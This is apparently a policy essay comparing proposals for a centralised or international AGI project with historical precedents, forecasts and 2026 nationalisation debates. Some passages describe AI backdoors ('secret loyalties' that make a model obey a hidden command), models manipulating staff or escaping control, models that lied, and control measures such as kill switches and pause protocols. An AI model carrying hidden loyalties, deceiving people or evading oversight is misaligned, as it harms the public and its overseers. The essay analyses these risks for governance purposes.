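The best case for the analogy concerns engineering. Levin and Maas argue that a crash programme works once researchers have divided a problem into parts that many people can work on at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. By 1942 physicists had a list of specific problems, such as how to enrich uranium and how to shape the explosives. If a government came to believe that such a list existed for AGI, Levin and Maas expect that its interest in cooperation would collapse suddenly, since a short, expensive sprint might then win everything.

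In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached that point, partly because no AI lab had secured even a few billion dollars a year. By December 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of a public conversation with Demis Hassabis, the industry was spending tens of billions of dollars on training its models. By Levin and Maas's test, then, investors think the sprint has begun. But Levin and Maas also expected a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project to cost more than private funders could afford. The first atomic bomb needed state money, whereas AI has come a very long way without it, which removes the most obvious reason for copying the project.

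Other reasons to centralise remain, such as security and control, but they depend on whether a government could still gather the work into one place. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, thinks it is too late for governments to monopolise the technology. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) identifies the Manhattan Project's lessons as talent and steady research funding, and argues that China is the country applying them. If those are the lessons, a government can apply them without centralising AI development.

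### CERN, Hassabis's proposal and MAGIC

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954. None could afford particle accelerators to match the American ones, and their physicists were leaving for the United States. Under its founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results public. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council.

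The arrangement has lasted for more than 70 years and produced first-rate physics, including the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. The Large Hadron Collider, which found it, took about ten years to build and cost about $475 million a year, by Levin and Maas's figures. The United States started building a larger collider by itself in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. One comparison doesn't prove much, but a legislature can cut a national budget more easily than it can leave a treaty with a dozen neighbouring countries.

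CERN has never had much to sell. Its most valuable by-product was the World Wide Web, and it gave the software away in 1993. Its members therefore never had to settle who would get the profits or which countries to exclude. CERN also didn't need a monopoly. American laboratories kept competing with it, and losing a race to a discovery could mean missing a Nobel Prize but didn't endanger national security. Politics still affected CERN, which ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

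Hassabis has wanted something like CERN for AI for a long time. In August 2026, he handed the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair, as well as chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026). He also heads Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs. He explained that AGI may be only a few years away and that he wanted time for strategy and governance. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) connects the restructuring with delayed models and a string of departures.

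On December 3, 2026, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Hassabis said he would still ideally prefer a collaboration like CERN. According to 虎嗅网's account, the world's best researchers would check one another's work and take the last steps to AGI together. Meanwhile, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would be released for use in science and medicine. Society would get many of the benefits early, while careful researchers handled the riskiest work.

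He gave two reasons why this hadn't happened. The first is that language turned out to be easier for machines than he had expected, and the internet already held an enormous amount of text to train on. He compared this to people finding oil just after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the equations of electromagnetism. Because the text was already there, AI became a product before the science was finished, and investment and commercial competition followed. The second is that the technology matured when international institutions were weak and the world was more divided than it had been for decades.

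These two reasons explain why nobody built a shared project in time, but they don't show that one would work badly. The first is hard to reverse because companies now know how to train language models. Hassabis seems to accept this. Fortune (2026) quoted him in April as saying, "We're only one actor in this now", with five or six other leading developers besides the Chinese labs. In January he had said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be useless unless the world agreed on at least minimum standards.

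Hassabis now campaigns for something smaller. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he asks for the American standards body mentioned earlier and doesn't bring up CERN. He models it on the industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The new body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he hoped to see it working before the end of the year. At the start of December he also backed a statement by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that humans must stay in control of AI. Burnham wants to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *AI或逼近自我进化临界点，英国首相划出红线，谷歌DeepMind CEO表态支持* (2026). People who cite "the Demis plan"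 as his current policy are therefore out of date, though it is still what he would like in a better world.

The comparison with CERN also has a flaw that better politics wouldn't fix. CERN has to publish its results, but an AI project that published the weights of a dangerous model would make that model available to everyone. A project that kept the weights secret would need guards, staff vetting and rules about who may use the model, and would soon resemble Los Alamos more than CERN.

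A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would create a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would be highly secure and focused on safety. Member states would pay for it jointly and share the benefits fairly. A moratorium would stop everyone else from developing advanced general-purpose systems, but companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks.

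MAGIC is the purest version of what the table in the first section calls a world project. If it worked as proposed, it would end the race. But the proposal doesn't address whether governments could agree to the moratorium or how they would enforce it, and the dilemma depends on those questions. If every major power would accept and obey a ban on building advanced AI outside MAGIC, they could probably also agree to pause building it everywhere, or to build it slowly in several places under inspection. The consortium might still be worth having, because it gives members something in return for not building advanced AI on their own.

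The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was running. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, thought the plan would preserve the American lead while opening Soviet sites to inspection, and wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A country that is behind in AI might see MAGIC the same way if the leading country supplied most of its staff and computers.

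### Intelsat and MacAskill's international project

Communications satellites resemble AI in a way that bombs and colliders do not, because a private company had something to sell early on. AT&T launched Telstar, which relayed television across the Atlantic, in July 1962. Congress didn't want AT&T to own the new business, so that August it created Comsat, a private company under government supervision, in which AT&T and other telephone companies could hold up to half the shares. European governments then negotiated as a group and signalled that they might build their own system.

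The result, in 1964, was the consortium later called Intelsat. Members paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their shares. Comsat, which represented the United States, began with about 61%, and the rules kept it above half however many countries joined. Important decisions also needed at least 12.5 percentage points of votes from other members, so the United States could block any decision but couldn't make the important ones alone. The founders expected to spend about $200 million, roughly a tenth of what the Manhattan Project had cost, on a far less ambitious system.

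Intelsat's first satellite, launched in 1965, carried 240 telephone calls at once. By July 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the first moon landing. Members received a return on their capital, and countries that could not have launched a satellite got international telephone lines at the same rates as rich ones. The 1964 agreement was deliberately temporary. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any member's vote at 40%. By the 1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter.

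Members had complaints too. Most of the early contracts went to American manufacturers. When France and West Germany built their Symphonie satellites, the United States would launch them only for experimental use, so that they couldn't compete with Intelsat. This helped persuade the Europeans to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which later took much of the world's commercial launch business. The Soviet Union and its allies set up a separate satellite network in 1971. Intelsat treated its members fairly well, but it still pushed some of them, and most of those it left out, to build alternatives.

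Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. The last four are included because they supply essential equipment or materials to chipmakers. Other countries, including China, could join later and invest. Members would ban training runs above a set amount of computation (10^27 operations in the draft) unless the project approved them. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI. Half of its computers would be outside the United States, every founding government would have access to a kill switch for the data centres, and each would hold one part of the encrypted model weights.

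Countries that stayed outside but kept to the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all AI-related trade. This is a more serious plan for dealing with outsiders than most such designs include, and it follows directly from the worry about provoking rivals.

Under MacAskill's proposal, the United States would get 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries in good standing 10%, with 23% left for later investors. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States and all the other founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass them. But companies can buy from the remaining 23%, and their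 shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone too. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but his draft treaty omits this safeguard. The treaty should include it if the project is meant to prevent a dictatorship.

MacAskill compares the project with three alternatives:

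| Alternative | What the international project would do better | What it would do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limit any one country's power; be more legitimate; share benefits; perhaps have a longer lead | Suffer from more bureaucracy; be harder to keep secure with more countries involved |
| Private companies under regulation | Be likelier to gain a monopoly, so that there is less racing and more time for safety; have better security | Concentrate power more |
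| A project led by the United Nations | Be easier to achieve; make fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; avoid deadlock in the Security Council | Be less legitimate; be less likely to include China, which could mean racing or conflict |

He tentatively prefers the international project to all three. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This is a large concession, because the project's main advantage over private companies is the extra time for safety. He also thinks governments are more likely to create such a project if American leaders expect AI to improve itself explosively, but that those leaders probably won't expect this.

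MacAskill lists reasons Washington might share control, such as shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. He also lists threats that allies could make. The Netherlands could withhold the machines that print advanced chips, or the allies could start their own project, as Europe did with Airbus. He notes that such threats didn't need to be very credible when Intelsat began, because the other countries were asking for so little.

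That seems right about the founding but is less reassuring about what comes afterwards. The United States accepted a smaller share in the 1970s partly because Comsat needed foreign ground stations and foreign callers for the telephone network to be useful. MacAskill's draft also has a temporary stage, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. By then the United States, with 52% of the votes and half the computers, might need its partners for very little. The kill switches and divided weights are meant to replace that dependence, but MacAskill suspects that the United States wouldn't accept the switches in the form he proposes.

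### The Soviet bioweapons programme

All of these designs except a purely national project rely on governments keeping a promise not to build advanced AI elsewhere. The Soviet Union broke a similar promise on an enormous scale. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. It was also one of the three countries that held the treaty's official copies.

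At about the time the treaty took effect, the Soviet government was expanding its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other medical products. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth but couldn't prove it. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, about 17 years after the treaty took effect.

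The Biological Weapons Convention is strong evidence that signing a treaty is not enough. The United States had given up its biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union continued its own despite signing. This looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than a trust dilemma, but many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote that he stopped believing this when he visited American sites in late 1991 and found them abandoned or converted to other work. If Soviet leaders shared the belief, the two countries may have been in a trust dilemma without realising it, because neither could inspect the other's laboratories. The treaty would then have failed more for lack of inspections than for lack of a common interest.

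How far this applies to AI depends on whether an AI project is easier to hide than a weapons programme. A biological weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant because the two use much the same equipment. The largest data centres are conspicuous and need chips that few companies can make, which makes inspection easier. Better algorithms, however, would let a cheat manage with fewer chips.

The consequences of being deceived are also different. The Soviet programme gave Moscow no decisive advantage, because the United States still had its nuclear weapons, and its only known victims were Soviet citizens. Moscow cheated for 17 years with little harm to the West. A government that believes superintelligence would be decisive can't count on cheating doing so little harm, and will want much better evidence of compliance than governments accepted in 1972.

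### What is different about AI

The Army hired nearly everyone in the world who could build an atomic bomb and was willing to build it for the Allies. In AI, private companies already lead, so a government that wanted to centralise it would have to take over, merge or contract with several of the richest companies on earth, whose staff can resign and in many cases move abroad. Intelsat shows that a legislature can bring a private pioneer, in that case AT&T, into a public arrangement. But Congress acted within two months of Telstar's launch, before satellites had earned anyone much money, whereas AI companies have had years to acquire customers, investors and lobbyists.

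AI can also be sold at a profit, which gives countries a great deal to fight over but a reason to cooperate. CERN's members found it easy to share because they had nothing to fight over. Intelsat's members stayed because it paid them, and the promise of profits is the main thing MacAskill's project can offer countries that hold back. A shared AI project would therefore probably have to resemble Intelsat more than CERN, with investors, dividends and disputes over contracts. It would also have a reason to hurry, since delay would cost its members money.

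Finally, there is no agreed test for when AGI has been achieved, whereas it was clear whether a bomb had exploded or a satellite had relayed a call. MacAskill's draft treaty defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people, and leaves a committee of experts to decide when that has happened. Hassabis said at MIT that today's systems still lack real originality and consistency, since they excel at hard problems but fail at basic ones, though someone else could list different gaps. Governments have also misjudged how far off AGI was. The US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on what Levin and Maas say we would now call AGI, when nobody had a workable idea of how to build it.

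A vague goal makes a ban harder to write, because the ban has to define what is forbidden, and a limit on computation goes out of date as algorithms improve. A vague goal also makes a project harder to end. The Army handed the bomb plants to a civilian commission at the start of 1947, because the war was over and the weapon existed. The leaders of an AGI project could always claim that the next system was the one that mattered, and keep the project's emergency powers until they had built it.

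## What a single national project would cost and gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made the best-known case for a US project in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his online essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be in charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He calls this a forecast, but he spends much of the chapter arguing that any other arrangement would be reckless.

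### Security, time and command

Aschenbrenner thinks no start-up could stop China's intelligence services from stealing the weights of a superintelligence if those services made the theft their top priority. Stopping them would take strict vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, sealed workplaces and physical protection for the data centres, some of which only a government can provide. He considers this almost sufficient reason on its own for a national project, because a company's precautions achieve little once a less careful government has the same model.

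He also wants time for safety work. If Western companies race each other, none can give up part of its lead over China for safety unless the others do the same, whereas a merged project could decide to wait. He thinks regulation might be enough if AI improved slowly, but he expects a year in which AI does most AI research and the situation changes every week. In his example, alignment tests look ambiguous and officials are considering a three-month delay to the next training run when they hear that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He would rather leave that decision to a chain of command than to rules written years earlier.

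His remaining argument is that superintelligence would be safer under government command than under a company's. He thinks the head of a company with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He argues that courts, Congress and officers who refuse unlawful orders have long restrained the American military, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed at their first test. He seems to mean OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

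Aschenbrenner imagines AI companies, cloud providers and the government forming a joint venture, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. The military wouldn't necessarily employ them. He expects the companies to sell civilian products once the worst danger has passed, much as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers for the government to build airliners. He admits he isn't confident the government would do the job well. Critics say that he hardly considers a pause, and that he is very pessimistic about agreements with China but oddly optimistic about avoiding a nuclear war with it.

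In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also called for a national effort. The top one of its 32 recommendations, as The Washington Times (2024) reported, was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, quotes the programme's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

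The Commission may not have wanted a single project, though. *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion, points out that the Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress could follow that advice by paying five companies to go faster, which would be nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's plan.

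*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the result of a year's work on how to set up and secure a national project, warns that such a project would be hard to establish. It also claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. If it is true, it weakens the case for a merger somewhat, because a project that hired from those labs would also hire their spies, at least until vetting caught them.

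### What a longer lead is worth

In a note for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that a single Western project (by which they more or less mean an American one) would gain much time. They agree that a merger would reduce racing at home, although teams inside the project might still compete with each other. They are much less sure how it would affect the race with China. That depends largely on the size of the American lead.

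A country with a long lead can pause at the most dangerous point, between human-level AI and superintelligence, and still come first. If the United States reached that point sooner, it could pause there for longer. Faster American development could therefore reduce racing during the most dangerous period.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that without a merger American companies would reach human-level AI in 24 months and China in 33, and that pooling chips would let a merged project work 25% faster.

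| What happens | US arrives (month) | China arrives (month) | US lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 24 | 33 | 9 |
| US merges and speeds up by 25% | 19.2 | 33 | 13.8 |
| China also speeds up by 25% | 19.2 | 26.4 | 7.2 |
| Bureaucracy cancels the US gain, and China still speeds up | 24 | 26.4 | 2.4 |

If only the United States speeds up, it can wait almost 14 months for safety research to catch up. China still arrives in month 33, so the United States has no more time in total, but it spends more of that time with the systems it most needs to study. If China speeds up by the same proportion, the American lead is shorter than if nobody had merged. China also arrives 6.6 months earlier, so everyone working on safety has less time.

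Forethought's best guess is that merging US AI companies into one project would make China speed up its own AI work, though nobody can say by how much. The merged project might also be slower than its pooled chips would allow, because of bureaucracy, a narrower range of ideas, or Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. The government could waste even a long lead, because after merging the companies to beat China, it would find it hard to explain why the project should pause at the critical moment.

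Some readers of the note thought that Hadshar and Davidson should have counted bureaucracy in favour of merging, because a slow merged project would leave more time for safety. One gave the example of nuclear fusion, where many groups learned quickly in the 1960s until one expensive type of reactor, the tokamak, took most of the funding and progress became very slow. Another replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, and that the difficulty of the problem had probably led to centralisation.

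Even if centralising slows research, the benefit depends on how far behind the rivals are. A slow American project gives everyone more time if they are ten years behind, but if they are nine months behind, as in the table, it mostly means that China gets to decide how carefully to proceed.

### Whether one project is harder to rob

One project has fewer security systems to defend than three companies do, and it could use the government's best protection. But spies also recruit insiders, and a crash programme would employ many people. If three labs with 100 staff each became a national project with 1,000, spies would have more than three times as many people to approach. They might also start earlier, before the project's defences were ready, because they could infer from the merger how much the United States valued AGI.

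A reader of the note argued for a single project using made-up probabilities. In the example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. Against three companies it has to divide its effort, so its chance against each falls to 33%, but its chance of stealing from at least one is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. The chance against each company would have to fall to about 21% before three companies were as safe as one project. This calculation treats the three break-ins as independent, which overstates the risk if all three companies use the same defences.

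In reply to a similar objection, one of the note's authors said that whether one project would be more secure than several matters less than whether security is good enough, and that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects to a very high standard. That is plausible if the companies accept the same intrusive measures that Aschenbrenner wants for a single project, though researchers may dislike being watched in either case.

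Better security would also stop some thieves more reliably than others. A criminal group or a poor country might give up on stealing model weights, which would slow the spread of dangerous AI. But China has some of the most capable spies in the world, and merging the American projects would give them more reason to try. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think centralising is more likely to limit the spread of AI than to keep the weights from China, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument because it starts with China.

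### How one project could ease a seizure of power

Hadshar and Davidson worry most about what a single project would do to American politics. The project would have more chips and researchers than any company has now, and no competitor with the skills and motive to expose its misconduct. It would feel less pressure to sell its best systems, so the rest of the country might have to make do with much weaker ones. It would also be closer to the White House, because a president could give one project much more attention than each of five companies.

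Taking over a country normally requires the cooperation of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry them out, and technicians have to keep the phones and electricity working. If enough of them refuse, the coup fails. A small group with sole access to a very capable AI might not need their cooperation. It could keep its best model secret, leaving Congress and the public with an older one, and use the secret model for planning, hacking and propaganda that would otherwise take thousands of people. Later, the group might use AI to control weapons directly.

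The group could also plant what Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties, hidden biases that make an AI serve a few people while it seems to serve everyone. For example, someone could train a model to give advice that subtly favours its makers, or to obey a hidden command. If the government then used that model across the civil service and armed forces, whoever had planted the loyalty could exploit it years later. Few people outside the project would know enough to find it. Competition doesn't remove this danger, because the head of a company in a fierce race has an excuse for skipping the checks.

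Aschenbrenner's comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here. He points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that nobody keeps it in check by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. But the military consists of people, and their willingness to refuse illegal orders is one of the safeguards he relies on. In a footnote, he says that the head of an AI company wouldn't need employees to cooperate in a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president or general in charge of a national project would have the same advantage.

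A project could also do harm without abusing its power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. By that standard, a project powerful enough to take over the world would deprive everyone outside it of freedom, however well it behaved.

All of this assumes that the AI does what its owners want. If the AI is more likely to escape their control, who they are matters less and how carefully they work matters more. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. They accept that this low estimate could be a reason they are wrong about centralising.

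### Several companies under regulation

Forethought's best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but Hadshar and Davidson are confident only that nobody should be very confident that it would be good. They also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a national project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of companies, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government can also use defence contracts to influence companies without merging them.

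The alternative they have in mind is several companies under regulation that limits racing and enforces good security. Readers objected to this alternative for several reasons.

One reader compared building AGI to drawing balls from an urn in which a few of the balls are disasters. If each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a disastrous AI, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23%, even if nobody is racing. The reader added that a good AI arriving three months before a bad one wouldn't help much, because destroying is easier than defending.

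The note's replies drew a different conclusion from the same variety. Five companies would make five attempts at alignment, and a company that succeeded could publish its method or use its AI to show that other systems were dangerous. One author would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The same author thought that, for the next few years, one good project was much more likely to rescue the rest, but that this could reverse once AI could design weapons that end the world.

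The same reader doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets, and expected regulation to go poorly. Rules strict enough to work would need some authority to decide who may train which models, when and how, and the reader thought this should count as centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson use the word more narrowly, for an arrangement in which only one organisation trains the basic models, and their meaning seems more useful here. A regulator that can stop five companies is powerful, but it doesn't own their AI, and all five employ people who could notice if it misused its authority.

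A harder objection to answer is that such regulation may never exist. When two members of the Commission discussed their AGI proposal with Axios (2025), neither the Trump administration nor Congress intended to regulate the industry much. But a government that won't regulate well may not run a project well either, and Hadshar and Davidson concede that good versions of both arrangements depend on a competent US government.

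In 2025, after companies had released models that blatantly lied and customers had used them anyway, the reader who brought up the urn became more doubtful that consumers would push companies towards safety. The author who had replied agreed, and said they were more worried about racing than before. They still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also that two were better than six.

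According to another reply, the case for a joint American and Chinese project is probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, because Washington can't regulate China. This conclusion fits the game models well.

### Safeguards inside a government project

A 2025 proposal recommends seven safety features for a US project, in case the government centralises AI development regardless of critics' objections. Each feature is suited to a somewhat different drawback of centralising.

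| Feature | How it would work | Cost it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Information channels | Urgent warnings go straight to the President; staff can dissent anonymously and have legal protection | Secrecy that hides bad news from those in charge |
| Emergency protocols | Any technical worker can stop a training run for a short time | Pressure to meet a deadline |
| Civilian board | Technical experts approve or block each major step | Loss of scrutiny from competitors |
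| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks that people follow the rules; another estimates the danger | A project that judges its own safety |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with a treaty | A race that nobody can end by agreement |
| Intelligence and scenario planning | A separate office tracks rivals and prepares for crises | Haste because of an imagined rival; escalation with a real one |
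| Plan for automated research | The project limits what AI researchers may do and how far they may speed up its work | Loss of human control |

Under the emergency protocol, a junior engineer who saw something alarming could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. The engineer would do this through a designated member of staff who had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision on when to resume.

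The board would also decide whether the project could continue at several checkpoints, including the start of training, the first use of a model inside the project, and any expansion of what the model has access to. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. US regulators already require something similar from nuclear reactor designers, who must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet write such a case for AI much more capable than today's. The proposal therefore allows for pauses, even though they would delay AGI.

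A single project could keep safety rules more easily, because it could stop development without losing customers to a less careful company. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer got ahead. A project created to beat China would have less of this advantage, since its leaders would feel much the same pressure from abroad.

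Most of the seven features are ways to slow or stop development. They might keep the project from building an AI it can't control, but they do much less to prevent its leaders from misusing a controllable one. The proposal leaves concentration of power largely outside its scope, although it includes planning for a coup by insiders. It also suggests modelling the board on the one that oversees US nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints that board's five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. But the AI board would judge only technical safety, so it might not obstruct a president who wanted a reliable AI in order to misuse it.

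### One project trains and many companies sell

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a design roughly halfway between one project and several, based on the stages in which developers build a model. The first stage, pretraining, usually needs the most compute and produces a general model from an enormous amount of text and other data. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks and build products on it.

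In the halfway design, a single project would do all the pretraining and test the resulting models for catastrophic risks. It could also train AI to help with its own research, but the law would bar it from doing anything else. More than five private companies would adapt its models, build products and compete to sell them.

Western companies would then no longer compete on the size of pretraining runs, because only one organisation would be doing them. Customers could still choose between suppliers. The project couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public, or use its profits and its best AI for lobbying.

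But the project would still have every new model before anyone else. It could use a model for its own research while the companies waited, or withhold it for safety reasons that outsiders couldn't check. If the project misbehaved, the companies couldn't easily replace it, because after a few years none of them would have recent experience of pretraining. The design therefore needs some limit on how far the project can get ahead of the companies it supplies.

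Forethought suggests that if one of several companies pulled far ahead, the government could make it sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. The same rule, applied to a national project, would let private companies keep some independent ability to study, and perhaps rebuild, what the project had made.

Conversely, several companies could keep doing their own pretraining but would need permission from a central body before training a significantly more capable model. This is close to the international regulator that Altman described to his staff, except that it would cover only the West.

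### The argument over nationalisation in 2026

The argument reached a wider public in 2026. In March Altman wondered aloud about the government nationalising AI companies and said it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Journalists, activists and think tanks were soon arguing about who should own the companies.

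In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a handful of oligarchs can't be trusted to control. He objects to a draft bill from Anthropic under which, as he describes it, regulators could block a model only if it might kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He is also appalled that researchers who see a real chance of human extinction keep working. He argues that people outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building an extinction machine or exaggerating its power to attract investors.

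Some readers took this as a call for a bailout. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman explained that he wanted the government to seize the companies, and suggested giving their owners $20 and bus fare. He also complains that the industry is embedding itself in the national security state. Seizing the companies wouldn't necessarily help with that, since that same state would then own them.

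The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders offer a more detailed plan in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They propose that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn their research arms into national laboratories and run their computing like a public utility. Staff would get civil service pay. The laboratories would stop doing rival training runs to impress investors, and would make AI more useful to the public instead of trying to replace people with AGI. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have smaller public AI labs.

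People who call for nationalisation can want opposite things. Aschenbrenner wants a government project that reaches superintelligence first, while Schneier and Sanders want one that stops pursuing it. The Schneier and Sanders plan would reduce the danger at home only if private companies such as Google stopped too. It also doesn't deal with foreign rivals, which worry them less because they doubt that AGI is a realistic goal.

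Other proposals would change who gets the profits without ending any race. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies. Trump administration officials have also discussed taking shares in AI companies, and Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for becoming more open to the idea. If the government owned half of each company, the companies would still compete, and the government would have a new financial reason not to slow them down.

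Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that state control would stifle innovation, reward companies for pleasing politicians, weaken the United States against its rivals and threaten free speech. His precedent is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and prices. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to reform the board, concluded that it served the airlines so faithfully that the only effective remedy was to abolish it.

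Thierer's point about innovation will persuade people who want AI to advance quickly, but those who fear superintelligence may see slower progress as a benefit. His point about political pressure is harder to dismiss. He notes that the Trump administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open in Illinois. Officials could use a similar stake in an AI company to pressure it over its models' answers.

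The People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank, replies that Trump doesn't need shares to do this. He has used regulatory power to pressure the broadcaster CBS, in which the government has no stake. The example shows that private ownership protects companies less than Thierer suggests, but not that public ownership would protect them more. The number of companies also matters. Viewers who distrust CBS can change the channel, but if one national project built all the most capable AI, its users would have no comparable alternative.

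Some supporters of public ownership share part of this worry. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that elites could keep control of a nationalised industry unless ownership was democratic as well as public. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation, and he counts licensing and extensive review among the harms of nationalisation. But Hadshar and Davidson's case for several companies assumes that the government can restrain them, perhaps by requiring permission for their largest training runs. If the government rejected licensing as well as nationalisation, as Thierer wants, their alternative would lose much of what makes it look safe.

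## Whether AI development must be paid for by profit

AI development needs funding whether a government licenses AI companies or takes them over. The premise that it needs profit combines three claims: that frontier AI costs vast sums, that only investors can supply the money, and that taking it forces a company to hurry. Any one of these could be false while the others are true. They became easier to check in autumn 2026, when Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

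### What frontier AI costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that can be converted into Anthropic shares.

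OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public, so less is known about its accounts. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company told investors its quarterly revenue had reached $10 billion and its operating loss had grown from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Revenue in the previous quarter | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion |
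| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion, before share-based pay |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

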